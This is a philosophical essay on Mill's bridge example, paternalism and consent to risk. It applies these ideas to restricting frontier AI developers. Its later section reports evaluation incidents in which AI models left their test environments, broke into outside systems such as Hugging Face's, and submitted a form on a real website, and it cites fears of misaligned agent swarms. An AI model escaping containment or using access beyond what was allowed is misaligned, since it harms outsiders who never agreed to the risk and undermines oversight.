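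Szerletics finds that speaking of autonomy instead does not help. In some theories, autonomy depends on how a person reaches a decision, and in others on what she decides or on the society around her. So a woman who has grown up under the Taliban and accepts a subordinate role may be autonomous on one theory and not on another. He also asks why autonomy should matter so much, given that a self-harming decision can have the same bad results whether or not it is autonomous.

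Szerletics is concerned about people whom others coerce without hesitation because they seem to lack capacity, and he does not conclude that the state may coerce everybody. He finds the same concern for these people in Mill, who complains in a footnote to *On Liberty* that juries would treat any departure from the commonplace as evidence of insanity. Szerletics speculates that Mill would have preferred to help such people decide for themselves.

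The traveller is a clear case, even if the boundary is blurred, because he does not know that the bridge is unsafe. We can see that this matters without a theory of autonomy. Lawyers also manage with rough tests. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity depends on whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Dworkin's Japanese speaker could do all of this with an interpreter, the kind of help Szerletics favours.

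The objection is much stronger for everyday risks. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, points out that many motorcyclists who refuse helmets are quite aware of the danger but may not vividly imagine a serious injury. She writes that they only "sort of know" it, and that people spend most of their lives in that condition. If a failure of imagination counts as ignorance, almost any reckless choice is non-voluntary, and soft paternalists may interfere nearly as often as hard ones. To keep the distinction, soft paternalists have to require only that a person know the material facts and have the "tolerable amount of common sense and experience" that Mill asks for, even if he does not feel the danger as keenly as others think he should.

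### Arneson for and against a stricter ban

The philosopher Richard Arneson attacked soft paternalism in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), arguing that Mill meant his ban on paternalism to be absolute and that Feinberg's rule was "a very severe hedging" of it. He claimed that Mill's principle, on its best interpretation, could meet the objections of recent critics and was more appealing than Feinberg's and Dworkin's alternatives.

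He later described this as an attempt to defend something close to hard anti-paternalism, the view that nobody may stop a competent adult who acts without coercion and does not wrongfully harm anyone who has not consented, even if his choice is badly informed. The bridge example is a problem for this view because the ignorant traveller is competent and nobody is coercing him. To keep the ban on paternalism absolute, a defender seems to need Mill's own explanation, that keeping the man off the bridge does not infringe his liberty because it deprives him of nothing he desires. Without that claim, Mill's rule against paternalism would need an exception for the traveller.

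By 2005 Arneson had come to defend hard paternalism. His earlier attempt to oppose it, he wrote, had been neither very consistent nor very successful. He now argued that Feinberg had to defend soft paternalism while rejecting hard paternalism. Feinberg compares a person's authority over his life to a nation's authority over its territory. But nations are entitled to ruin themselves through delusion, and nobody thinks the United States would be entitled to send troops into Mexico to stop the Mexican government from acting on false theories. If people were sovereign in that sense, they would be as free to act in ignorance as with knowledge.

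To answer the hard paternalist, Feinberg has to explain why it matters so much whether a choice is just voluntary enough or falls just short. Arneson points out that luck can let a person live very well without choosing carefully, or bring disaster every time to someone who does. He also argues on grounds of fairness that anti-paternalism, to put it aggressively, looks like "an ideology of the good choosers", because people who are bad at making choices gain most from sensible paternalistic laws and tend to be worse off to begin with.

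Arneson's hardest example is a young man who wants to die because of a disappointment. The man is not ill or deceived, and he knows that he would get over it. Arneson argues that Feinberg's principles would forbid the law to interfere, and that something has therefore gone badly wrong. In real life, anyone who met such a man would have good reason to doubt that his choice was voluntary enough, but Arneson stipulates that it is. The example counts against an absolute right, one that holds however slight the interference and however much the person stands to lose. It counts less against a strong presumption against interference.

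None of this is a reason to leave Mill's traveller alone, since a hard paternalist would seize him too. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that he may be stopped, so the example cannot show who is right about travellers who know the danger. A writer for the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, who opposes hard paternalism in principle, calls the bridge probably the most famous case of soft paternalism and expects his readers to accept it. Conly has cited the same example to support something much closer to hard paternalism.

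### The bridge and the large soda

New York's mayor Michael Bloomberg wanted to ban the sale of sugary drinks in servings of more than sixteen ounces. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Limiting What We Can Eat*, the city's board of health issued the limit, but the courts overrode it. Conly defended the limit in the *New York Times* and claimed Mill's support. Aaron Ross Powell reports in *Paternalism and Barbarism* that she wrote that Mill would let others stop us when we are "acting out of ignorance and doing something we'll pretty definitely regret". Her example was the broken bridge, which nobody wants to fall from. She argued that soda drinkers also act in ignorance, because they underestimate its dangers, so the city may make it harder for them to drink so much.

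Powell, a libertarian, replied by printing Mill's passage in full. Conly had left out the condition that there be no time to warn the traveller, and the second sentence, about dangers that are not certain. Powell is right on both points, since there are years in which to warn a soda drinker and no single cup is certain to harm him. Powell could have added that Mill says nothing about regret. Mill's argument is about what the traveller desires as he steps onto the bridge, not what a soda drinker may wish twenty years later.

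Conly has a better case in her book, in which a friend is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would grab his arm even if she had had time to warn him and he had refused to believe her. A soft paternalist can agree, since the friend is still mistaken about what he is about to drink. But Conly thinks many errors persist in this way even after people are given the right information. When she wrote, about a fifth of American adults smoked despite public education and expensive cigarettes, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't. If warnings often do no good, she could ask Powell why it matters that there is time to give one.

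A warning can fail for different reasons. Dworkin's Japanese speaker never receives it. Soda drinkers usually receive it but give it less weight than Conly would. Some of them have miscalculated and others simply like soda, but a rule about cup sizes treats them all alike. In his review of Conly's book, Dworkin objects that many of her examples assume that people put health before their other aims. He mentions competitive eaters who risk choking, and Justice Jackson, who kept working despite warnings that he would die sooner. Conly would have to show that most people who buy large sodas are more like the friend with the antifreeze than like Jackson, and the bridge example does not show this.

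The soda limit is much gentler than Mill's bystander in one way, because nobody seizes the customer, who can still buy two cups. The limit binds the seller in order to protect willing buyers, which Dworkin calls impure paternalism. But it doesn't expire, and it also applies to people who know what they are drinking, whereas a bystander who follows Ten's rule lets go once the traveller knows the danger and objects. Cohen suggests that stopping the traveller and restricting cup sizes may differ in kind as well as in degree.

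Powell's other main argument is weaker. He calculates that a 32-ounce cola has 388 calories and a 20-ounce white chocolate mocha 500, and infers that Conly wants to correct the tastes of people she looks down on. Hanna would call this an objection to an inconsistent ban, not to paternalism itself. Mill would have opposed the soda limit, and the closest policy to it in *On Liberty* is a label on bottles of poison, but his opposition does not show that the limit was wrong. Conly's book argues that there is no natural line between informed and uninformed choices, and that paternalism is acceptable whenever its benefits exceed its costs. Whether or not that argument succeeds, it does not depend on Mill, and she should not have used half of his example to support it.

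## Why protecting people who have not consented needs a different justification

New York's soda limit would have restricted sellers to protect buyers, who could have avoided the sugar by not ordering it. Many restrictions on business protect people who are not customers. A town that stops a quarry owner from blasting near houses protects the neighbours, who are no safer if the owner fully understands explosives but blasts anyway.

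Soft paternalism cannot justify restricting people to protect others who have not consented, because it allows interference only for the actor's own sake. The case for protecting those third parties rests on their interests instead, and this changes almost all of the reasoning that follows.

| Question | Soft paternalism | Protecting third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interest counts? | The actor's own | That of the people he endangers |
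| Whose consent matters? | His | Theirs |
| What does a warning to the actor achieve? | He can choose knowingly, so the reason for force is gone | He may decide to stop, but if he goes on, the others are in as much danger as before |
| When must the interference end? | Once he understands the danger and can think clearly | Once the danger to the others has passed or become small enough, or they have agreed to it |
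| Who may judge whether the risk is worth taking? | The actor | The people at risk, or someone who answers to them, but not the actor alone |

Mill would have the law require a label on bottles of poison, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous. The label is enough to protect a buyer who might otherwise swallow the poison by mistake, but it doesn't protect the victim of someone who bought it to poison another person. To deal with poisoners, Mill suggests a register in which the seller enters the buyer's name and address, the time of the sale, the quantity and the buyer's stated purpose.

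Mill also accepts restrictions on people who already know the danger. He would let the law penalise a man for getting drunk if a court had previously convicted him of drunken violence. The man probably knows better than anyone what drink does to him, so a soft paternalist who cared only about the drinker would have to leave him alone. Mill restricts him to protect the people he might attack.

### Who may judge the motive

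Mill leaves the warned traveller free to cross because only the traveller can weigh his motive for crossing against the danger to his own life. A carter whose cart might fall from the bridge onto boats below also knows how much he wants to cross, but the people in the boats would bear most of the loss. Mill's reason for deferring to the traveller assumes that the person who chooses also bears the danger, so it gives no one authority to accept danger on behalf of others. The traveller's judgement that the risk is worth taking therefore settles whether he may cross, but the carter's judgement doesn't settle whether he may endanger the people in the boats.

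The carter might have an excellent motive, such as taking medicine to a village. But the villagers and their doctor can judge how much the medicine matters at least as well as he can, and the boatmen can ask them. The more his case for crossing depends on benefits to other people, the less reason there is to treat his opinion of that case as final.

Later in chapter V, Mill says that a person should be free in his own concerns but not "free to do as he likes in acting for another", even if he claims that the other's affairs are his own. The state must also keep "a vigilant control" over any power it allows one person to have over others. Mill was thinking of husbands and fathers, and he complains that people talk as if a man's children were literally a part of him. The carter does not act for the boatmen as a father acts for his child, so the remark does not strictly apply to him. But a father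 is supposed to decide for the child's good, and he usually loves the child. If the state may overrule him, it hardly has more reason to defer to a carter who has never met the people below.

### Cigarette makers and polluters

The justification for restricting a business therefore depends on whether it endangers its customers or other people. In impure paternalism, the law restricts one group to protect people in another group from their own choices. Dworkin's examples include licensing doctors to protect patients and banning the manufacture of cigarettes to protect smokers.

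Dworkin's early essay rejects the argument that the cigarette ban is not paternalistic because, like a limit on factory smoke, it stops manufacturers from making other people ill. It describes the comparison as "mistaken theoretically and hypocritical in practice". Smokers could choose to avoid the harm, which happens only with their active cooperation, while people downwind of a factory are harmed just by breathing. A cigarette maker can at least reply that nobody is complaining about him. Dworkin thinks that impure paternalism may need stronger arguments than the pure kind, because the manufacturer loses some liberty and cannot even be told that it is for his own good.

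The ability to avoid the harm does not clearly separate smokers from the people downwind, who could sell their houses and move. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin uses consent to draw the contrast instead. A smoker who has the relevant information consents to the harm. This is the better test, since a family does not agree to breathe soot by failing to move away from it. A cigarette maker who hid the evidence about cancer could lose the defence that his customers consented, because they agreed to something less dangerous than what they got. Their consent also does not cover a child who breathes the smoke at the next table.

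### Why consent removes the complaint

The legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* means that a willing person suffers no wrong, which is different from suffering no harm. If a guide's client knows the odds, crosses anyway and breaks his leg, he has been harmed. But people who complain of being wronged usually mean that someone else made a decision about their body or property that was theirs to make, and the client made this decision himself.

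In *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011), Dworkin states the idea as a rule that a person "cannot be wrongfully harmed by conduct to which he has fully consented". Feinberg relies heavily on this maxim. As Arneson explains, Feinberg accepts only wrongful harm and wrongful offence to others as good reasons for criminal laws, and he uses the maxim to exclude what people have agreed to. Without it, the state could ban cigarettes or the guide's expeditions simply to prevent harm to others. The law does not follow the maxim completely, since a man accused of murder cannot defend himself by proving that the victim consented.

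One person's consent removes only that person's complaint. In *Assumption of Risk and Negligence* (1957), the barrister Douglas Payne discusses a golf club that has put a tee dangerously close to a busy road. A pedestrian hit by a ball may be able to sue the club, but a golfer hit while crossing the road to the next tee probably cannot, because he accepted that risk when he came to play. Some lawyers say that the golfer's consent gives the club a defence, while Payne argues that the club was never negligent towards him. On either view, the club cannot use the golfer's consent against the pedestrian.

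### The traveller and the quarry

Suppose a traveller chooses to cross a bridge, knowing there is a 1 in 100 chance that it will collapse and kill them. A quarry owner plans a season of blasting that will put the same risk of death on each of 200 neighbours, none of whom has agreed to it. Multiplying the number of people by the risk to each gives the expected number of deaths, which is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 on the bridge and 200 × 0.01 = 2 at the quarry.

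The quarry is a different kind of case from the bridge because one man judges his own motive for a risk that 200 other people take. Two expected deaths are also worse than a hundredth of one, but the total does not make the cases different in kind. If 200 informed travellers crossed 200 such bridges, the expected number of deaths would also be two, and Mill would not stop any of them, because each would have judged his own motive for taking his own risk.

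| Case | Expected deaths | Expected deaths among people who have not agreed |
|---|---|---|
| One informed traveller crosses | 0.01 | 0 |
| 200 informed travellers cross | 2 | 0 |
| The owner blasts without knowing the danger | 2 | 2 |
| The owner blasts, fully informed | 2 | 2 |
| The neighbours hear a warning and stay | 2 | 2 |
| 199 neighbours agree and one does not | 2 | 0.01 |

If the owner does not know about the danger, somebody should tell him, and he may well stop. If he already knows, a soft paternalist has no further reason to interfere, but the neighbours are in just as much danger. His knowledge arguably makes matters worse, because he is now exposing them deliberately. Even if he lives on the site and shares the risk, he can accept it only for himself.

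Warning the neighbours helps more, because some may go away for the season or shelter during the blasts, which lowers their risk at their own expense. But those who stay at home have not agreed to the risk. English law reached a similar conclusion about workmen. According to LawTeacher's *Smith v Baker* (2018), a man drilled holes in rock near a crane that sometimes swung stones over his head without warning, and he was fully aware of the danger. Payne explains that under the earlier cases, the courts would have treated him as consenting because he knowingly kept working without complaint. In 1891 the House of Lords held that consent was a question of fact, and that continuing to work did not by itself prove it. The neighbours have a stronger case than the driller, who was at least paid to be there. If knowing about the danger counted as consent, the owner could force 200 people to choose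 between their homes and their safety just by putting up a notice.

Now suppose that 199 of the neighbours, all adults who know the figures, freely agree to the blasting in return for a payment. The expected number of deaths is still two, but only the neighbour who has not agreed can still complain. The others' agreement has not lowered her own risk, which is still 1 in 100. The traveller may choose to take the same risk, but the owner may not simply impose it on her.

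Her claim is only that the owner should not put her life at risk, which does not necessarily give her a veto over the whole quarry. He might meet the claim by shielding her house, blasting while she is away, or offering her a sum that she accepts. If none of this works, a 1 in 100 chance of death is a large risk to impose on somebody for the sake of stone, though her refusal would carry much less weight if the chance were 1 in 10 million.

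The expected number of deaths also does not show how a risk is shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* compares exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. Someone who only wanted to minimise expected deaths would endanger the one person, because the expected number of deaths would be 0.9 rather than 1. By the same reasoning, it could be better for the quarry owner to direct all the blasts at a single cottage.

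The owner may also be lucky and kill nobody. If the 200 risks are independent, the chance of this is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. Even then, he will have gambled with other people's lives. The same entry describes a decision not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it, when the bridge has an even chance of falling. Even if the bridge holds, most people would say that the decision was wrong. So the neighbours can object before anyone dies, and Mill's view allows this because he counts the probability of damage as well as damage itself.

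### The risks of ordinary life

A critic may reply that this would forbid ordinary life as well as reckless blasting. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the risk of death for everybody in it, without asking them first. If each resident had an absolute right against every such risk, any one of them could keep all the others off the road, which the entry on risk calls "a society of stalemates".

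Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Sune Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two possible solutions. One is to say that a risk violates someone's rights only if the probability of harm is above some threshold. Nozick had already seen the difficulty with this. People generally think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so if a harm that is sure to happen can violate rights however small it is, it seems arbitrary to set a minimum probability for a harm that might not happen.

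The other way out is to deny that the right is absolute. The entry on risk suggests that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. Reciprocity is part of its account of when the right is outweighed. I may endanger you a little by driving if you may do the same to me, provided that the whole arrangement is fair and benefits each of us. Driving roughly passes this test, but the quarry fails it because the neighbours put no comparable risk on the owner, and better roads are too small a benefit to make up for a 1 in 100 chance of death.

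Mill would accept much of the critic's point, since he holds that harm to others does not always justify interference. Similarly, he calls it "in principle undeniable" that society may control employers to enforce sanitary precautions and protect workers in dangerous jobs, but he thinks leaving people to themselves is better, other things being equal.

The risk to the neighbours is therefore a reason to consider a restriction, but it doesn't settle whether to impose one. The town still has to consider how likely and how bad the harm is, who benefits, and whether something gentler than a ban would work. For frontier AI, even the standard for an acceptable risk is unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved questions how to define risk criteria that are meaningfully tied to harms, and how to trade off competing aims when uncertainty is high and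 many effects are hard to quantify.

### Who judges instead

Even if the owner should not have the last word, the state may not judge any better. An official may know nothing about quarries, or may ban the blasting as a favour to a rival firm. Mill called it a "great evil" to add unnecessarily to government power. Dworkin writes of lawmakers' "ignorance, ill-will and stupidity", and gives the history of American drug laws as an example.

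But Mill's sharpest warning about public judgement concerns purely personal conduct, so it does not apply here. When the public interferes with such conduct, he says, the odds are that it "interferes wrongly and in the wrong place". On duties to others, he says the public is often wrong but more often right, because people have to judge only how the conduct affects themselves. The neighbours can know that they don't want to be killed by flying rock without understanding the owner's plans in life.

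They may be wrong about how far the rock will fly, and the owner may be the best expert available on that. But knowing the size of a risk does not give him the authority to impose it on other people. He is a bad judge of whether the blasting is worth the danger because he collects the profit while others face most of the danger. An official who lives in another county has the same fault to a lesser degree, since he will not be hit either. This is a reason to prefer officials whom the neighbours can remove, and to ask the neighbours themselves where practical.

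Dworkin proposes two safeguards for paternalistic laws. The authorities should bear a heavy burden of proof, and they should use the least restrictive measure that works. He would rather let two men ruin themselves than unjustly deprive one of liberty. That preference is reasonable when the two men chose their own ruin, but much less so when they are the quarry owner's neighbours. Dworkin contrasts his burden of proof with the rule for new drugs, which requires the manufacturer to produce some evidence of safety. The second safeguard also applies to the quarry. If smaller charges would protect the houses, the town need not close it.

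### Paying people for the risk

The owner might avoid the state's judgement by paying the neighbours enough to accept the danger. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed something similar for AI developers in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023). He argues that even a strict libertarian, who wants as little government as possible, can object when a neighbour's factory fills the air with lead dust, and that the factory should pay for the damage. In his view, a company commits "theft with extra steps" when it takes huge risks with other people's lives, keeping the gains if it succeeds and leaving them the losses if it fails.

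Ordinary liability insurance would not solve the problem, because it pays out after the disaster. An insurer could sell cover against the end of the world very cheaply, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore wants developers to pay each person in advance for permission to risk that person's life. He compares this with aeroplanes, which pose a tiny risk to the people below, each of whom might be owed a tiny sum.

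In the comments on *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, one reader put a rough price on the risk. He took a forecast that gave a 0.38 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and valued the world at twenty years of its economic output. Spread over 77 years, this came to about $100 billion a year, which he called a vast underestimate because it left out the value of human life. Another reader objected that lawmakers would have to assess harms that had not yet happened, and could abuse that discretion to punish activities that ought to be free.

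A third reader would accept a 16 per cent chance of death for a million dollars, but would refuse any sum if he already had fifty million. He concluded that a single rich person could make the developers uninsurable. If people may turn the money down, one refusal can block the whole project, however small the risk, as with the last neighbour. If they must take it, they are compensated without having consented, and somebody else, probably a government, has set the price of their lives, so payment does not avoid the question of who judges.

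Soares replied that he had not meant the scheme as a finished policy. His point was that taking risks with what belongs to others, without being able to cover the losses, is "an indirect form of probabilistic theft". The objections to the payments don't refute that point, and it doesn't depend on any mistake by the developers. Soares thinks they have no idea what they are doing, but they would owe the money even if they understood the danger perfectly. He doubts that the world could organise such payments and argues for a global shutdown of AI development, enforced by states, until people know how to do it safely.

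## Why the bridge example does not justify restricting AI developers

Soares objects to AI development on behalf of the people it endangers, so he has to deal with consent, compensation and the price of a life. Mill's bridge seems to offer a simpler argument for restriction, one that considers only the developers:

1. Others may stop a person from walking into a disaster he would not choose, and he loses no liberty when they do.
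2. AI developers do not want an AI catastrophe.
3. So a government that restricts AI developers takes no real liberty from them.

This argument is a reconstruction and no particular author makes it, though Conly uses the bridge example to make a similar argument against large sodas. If the argument worked, a government would not have to weigh the developers' freedom against anybody's safety, because restricting them would not reduce their freedom. The government also would not have to argue with them about values, since they already want to avoid the disaster.

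The second premise is probably true. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, goes further. He believes his company can build AI safely, but writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

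The first premise is the weak one, because it leaves out most of Mill's conditions. In Mill's example, the traveller doesn't know about the danger, somebody has ascertained that the bridge is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. None of these conditions holds for AI developers.

### Mill's conditions applied to developers

Developers know that their work is dangerous. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, and calls building the technology too fast "reckless". Altman has warned that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. In his statement of OpenAI's principles, quoted by TechRadar, he acknowledges that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and an account of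 each new model's behaviour on release.

Their staff know too. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Representative Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. A bystander who shouted to these people that AI might be dangerous would be telling them what they had already signed. (A developer may still be unaware of a particular fault in a particular model, which is a different matter.)

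There has also been plenty of time for warnings. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, and people have publicly proposed a pause since at least 2023. In September 2026 he worried that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Even that timeline would leave months to warn a developer, while Mill's bystander has only seconds to warn the person crossing the bridge.

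Nobody has ascertained how large the danger from AI is, and informed people disagree about whether developers can reduce it while they continue building. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like rolling dice, and thinks that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Other informed people doubt that AI threatens humanity's survival at all.

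A bystander's certainty that frontier AI will end in disaster is not enough to justify restricting its developers, since otherwise anyone who felt certain could use force on anyone who disagreed. The bystander could answer that the developers are simply mistaken. Amodei, who has promised to stop if he comes to believe that building AI safely is impossible, looks like a traveller who would turn back if he believed the warning about the bridge. Conly's friend with the antifreeze had also been told the truth, and even a soft paternalist would grab his arm. But anyone can find out what is in the friend's glass by reading the bottle. No comparable check exists for the claim about frontier AI, and the developers themselves hold much of the relevant evidence.

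Stopping the developers would also deprive them of things they want. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. As long as catastrophe is only possible, a ban may take away a real chance of achieving both goals. If catastrophe were certain, a ban would take away neither, because he could not have achieved them anyway.

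Suppose a developer kept its models on a sealed island, where an accident could hurt only the adult staff, who all knew the odds and had accepted them. Mill's rule would be to warn the company and let it continue. A hard paternalist might still want to close the island, but would need an argument other than the bridge example.

### Competition as "excitement or absorption"

A defender of the argument might reply that developers know about the danger but are in no state to think about it. Mill lets others stop a traveller even when harm is uncertain if "excitement or absorption" keeps him from reflecting properly. Companies racing to build the most powerful technology in history might fit that description. Amodei himself says that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom".

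Still, unlike the man in Mill's example, who cannot reflect, the developers reflect at length. Amodei's November essay runs to about 4,000 words. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports two decisions that the essay announced. Anthropic put off the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps may well be much too small, but a company that takes them can evidently stop and think.

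Competition mostly affects developers' incentives rather than their judgment. Each may calmly calculate that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a rival without making the world any safer. A driver who keeps up with fast traffic because braking would cause a crash is not delirious. If his speed is a problem, the solution has to cover the other drivers as well. For AI, this raises the question of agreements among developers.

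The reply would also justify too much interference. Airlines and newspapers compete fiercely, and if rivalry were enough to impair judgement in Mill's sense, officials could treat almost anyone who runs a business as they would treat a man with a fever. Commercial pressure does bias people, which is a good reason not to let developers decide alone how much danger other people should bear. But the purpose of that limit is to protect those other people, who would need protection even if every developer were perfectly calm.

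### The people outside the laboratory

No frontier developer works in complete isolation from other people. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems, the models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. OpenAI confirms this in its technical report and describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released.

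Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). Two of the organisations did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). In September the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the wider search identified four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet.

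In October, Anthropic disclosed further, milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies.

None of these incidents did much damage. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm in its three cases, and Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how bad an AI disaster could be. Amodei's fear that a more capable swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is a forecast that others may reasonably doubt.

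The incidents are much better evidence about who bears the risk. Hugging Face was not a party to OpenAI's test. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*), but forgiving an intrusion afterwards is different from agreeing to the risk beforehand. The two organisations that first heard of the intrusions from Anthropic could not have agreed to a risk they did not know about.

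People who misuse AI endanger outsiders as well. A person whose data is stolen with the help of AI may never have chosen to use it. Landymore describes a spate of hacks that autumn in which attackers used AI or were suspected of using it. Attackers can also use non-frontier models, so these hacks do not by themselves show that the leading developers are to blame.

When a criminal misuses a model, its developer can say that somebody else caused the harm. AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that developers cannot control all downstream uses of their models and that it is futile to hold them to account as if they could. Brown reads the harm principle as allowing society to restrict only conduct that itself causes harm, and on that reading Mill might have agreed with AEI. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* notes that Mark Tunick has recently defended this reading because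 he thinks nothing else explains why Mill resisted legal interference with prostitutes. On Lyons's reading, society may restrict the developer if that would prevent the harm.

Mill's remarks on poison suggest an answer somewhere between the two. He would make a shopkeeper who sells arsenic record the buyer's name and stated purpose, even though a shopkeeper who sells it to a murderer has killed nobody. He was therefore willing to burden suppliers because of what their customers might do to others, though a register is a much lighter burden than a ban. AEI's objection doesn't apply to the July incidents, because there was no downstream user. The models were being tested, and the companies were responsible for the tests.

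### The rock climber and the driver in the fog

Like the bridge example, an analogy from rock climbing puts the danger in the wrong place. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so she would land harder. The philosophers conclude that the onlooker should not give it to her.

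They then make a parallel argument about AI. They assume that a serious safety failure is bound to happen, and that it will be worse the more powerful AI is at the time. A safety measure that delays the first failure would then make it worse, because AI would grow more powerful in the meantime. In a more careful version, they use expected damage instead of certain damage, but still assume that a failure will occur. They present the argument as a puzzle, and say that anyone who finds its conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to reject.

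The climber, like Mill's traveller, is certain to fall. But the onlooker only refuses to help her, while Mill's bystander uses force. If the climber knows she will fall and wants to go on, the onlooker may withhold the chalk but, on Mill's principles, may not drag her down.

The climber is also alone on the rock. In the AI case, Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and most of the dead would not be AI developers. Suppose instead that a crowd is standing below the climber. The reasoning about expected damage still works, since it counts anyone's injuries. But besides giving or withholding the chalk, the onlooker now has a third option, to stop the climb for the crowd's sake. Someone who thinks only about the climber will easily overlook this option, because stopping a competent adult for her own good seems officious.

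The mathematician Olle Häggström uses a car instead of a bridge. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and writes, "You need to stop the car!" He first took Amodei to be offering to slow down to 50 km/h, but after the November essay he thought 85 was closer.

A car heading for a canyon is a good picture of recklessness, but Mill's rule for a lone traveller would not justify stopping the driver by force, because the driver knows the canyon is there and nobody knows where the edge is. Häggström's demand makes much more sense if other people in the car want to get out. Whether all of humanity is in the car, and what it has agreed to, are separate questions.

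### The opposite mistake

The failure of the bridge argument does not show that a government must limit itself to publishing warnings about AI. Someone might think it does, because Mill writes that where there is only a danger, a person ought to be "only warned", and nobody has ascertained that frontier AI will cause a catastrophe.

Mill says that the man at the bridge should be warned, "not forcibly prevented from exposing himself to it". This applies only to people who expose themselves to danger. When someone exposes others, as the carter exposes the people in the boats, Mill's second maxim applies, and a probability of damage can be enough to justify interference.

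Accounts of Mill's views on poison can encourage the mistake. Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to classical-liberal thinkers, states that for goods that may be used to harm others, Mill "sides with warnings". But Mill proposes labels to protect the buyer, and a register of sales to guard against poisoners. A notice that an AI system can help people attack hospitals would likewise do nothing to protect the hospitals, and might even attract customers who want to attack them.

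Bronwyn Howell gives a better reason for restraint in an interview published by AEI. She argues that precaution presumes we know which harms to look for. With a new medicine we more or less do, because the people at risk are the ones who take it and scientists know a good deal about what dose would be unsafe. She is right that rules are harder to write when nobody can list the harms. But her comparison also shows why warnings alone are not enough for AI. Patients can refuse a medicine after reading the leaflet, but they have no such choice about whether criminals use AI to shut down their hospital's computers.

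When the danger is to others, uncertainty about it still affects how strict a rule should be and how soon the authorities should review it. A remote or speculative danger may not justify any restriction.

### What the choice of ground changes in law

The bridge example supports telling developers about dangers they do not know of, and perhaps a short pause while they take in the information. Protecting third parties can support much stronger restrictions.

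| Measure | For the developer's own sake, as at the bridge | For people who have not agreed to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer about a danger | Yes | Yes, though it may not be enough |
| Impose a short pause | Only until the developer understands the danger | Until the danger to others is small enough |
| Require tests by outsiders | At most to inform the developer | Yes, and the regulator may act on the results |
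| Make the developer pay for harm to others | No | Yes |
| Require approval before release | No | Yes, if the danger is serious enough |
| Limit how fast capabilities grow | No | Possibly, if milder measures would fail |

People who campaign for binding rules already argue that the rules are needed to protect the public. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", not that the companies needed protection from themselves.

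Legislators define the danger in the same way. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with a 2026 federal draft. All three define catastrophic risk by death, serious injury and damage to property. The federal draft also counts some events as critical safety incidents even if nobody has been harmed yet, which fits Mill's view that the probability of damage matters too.

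By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

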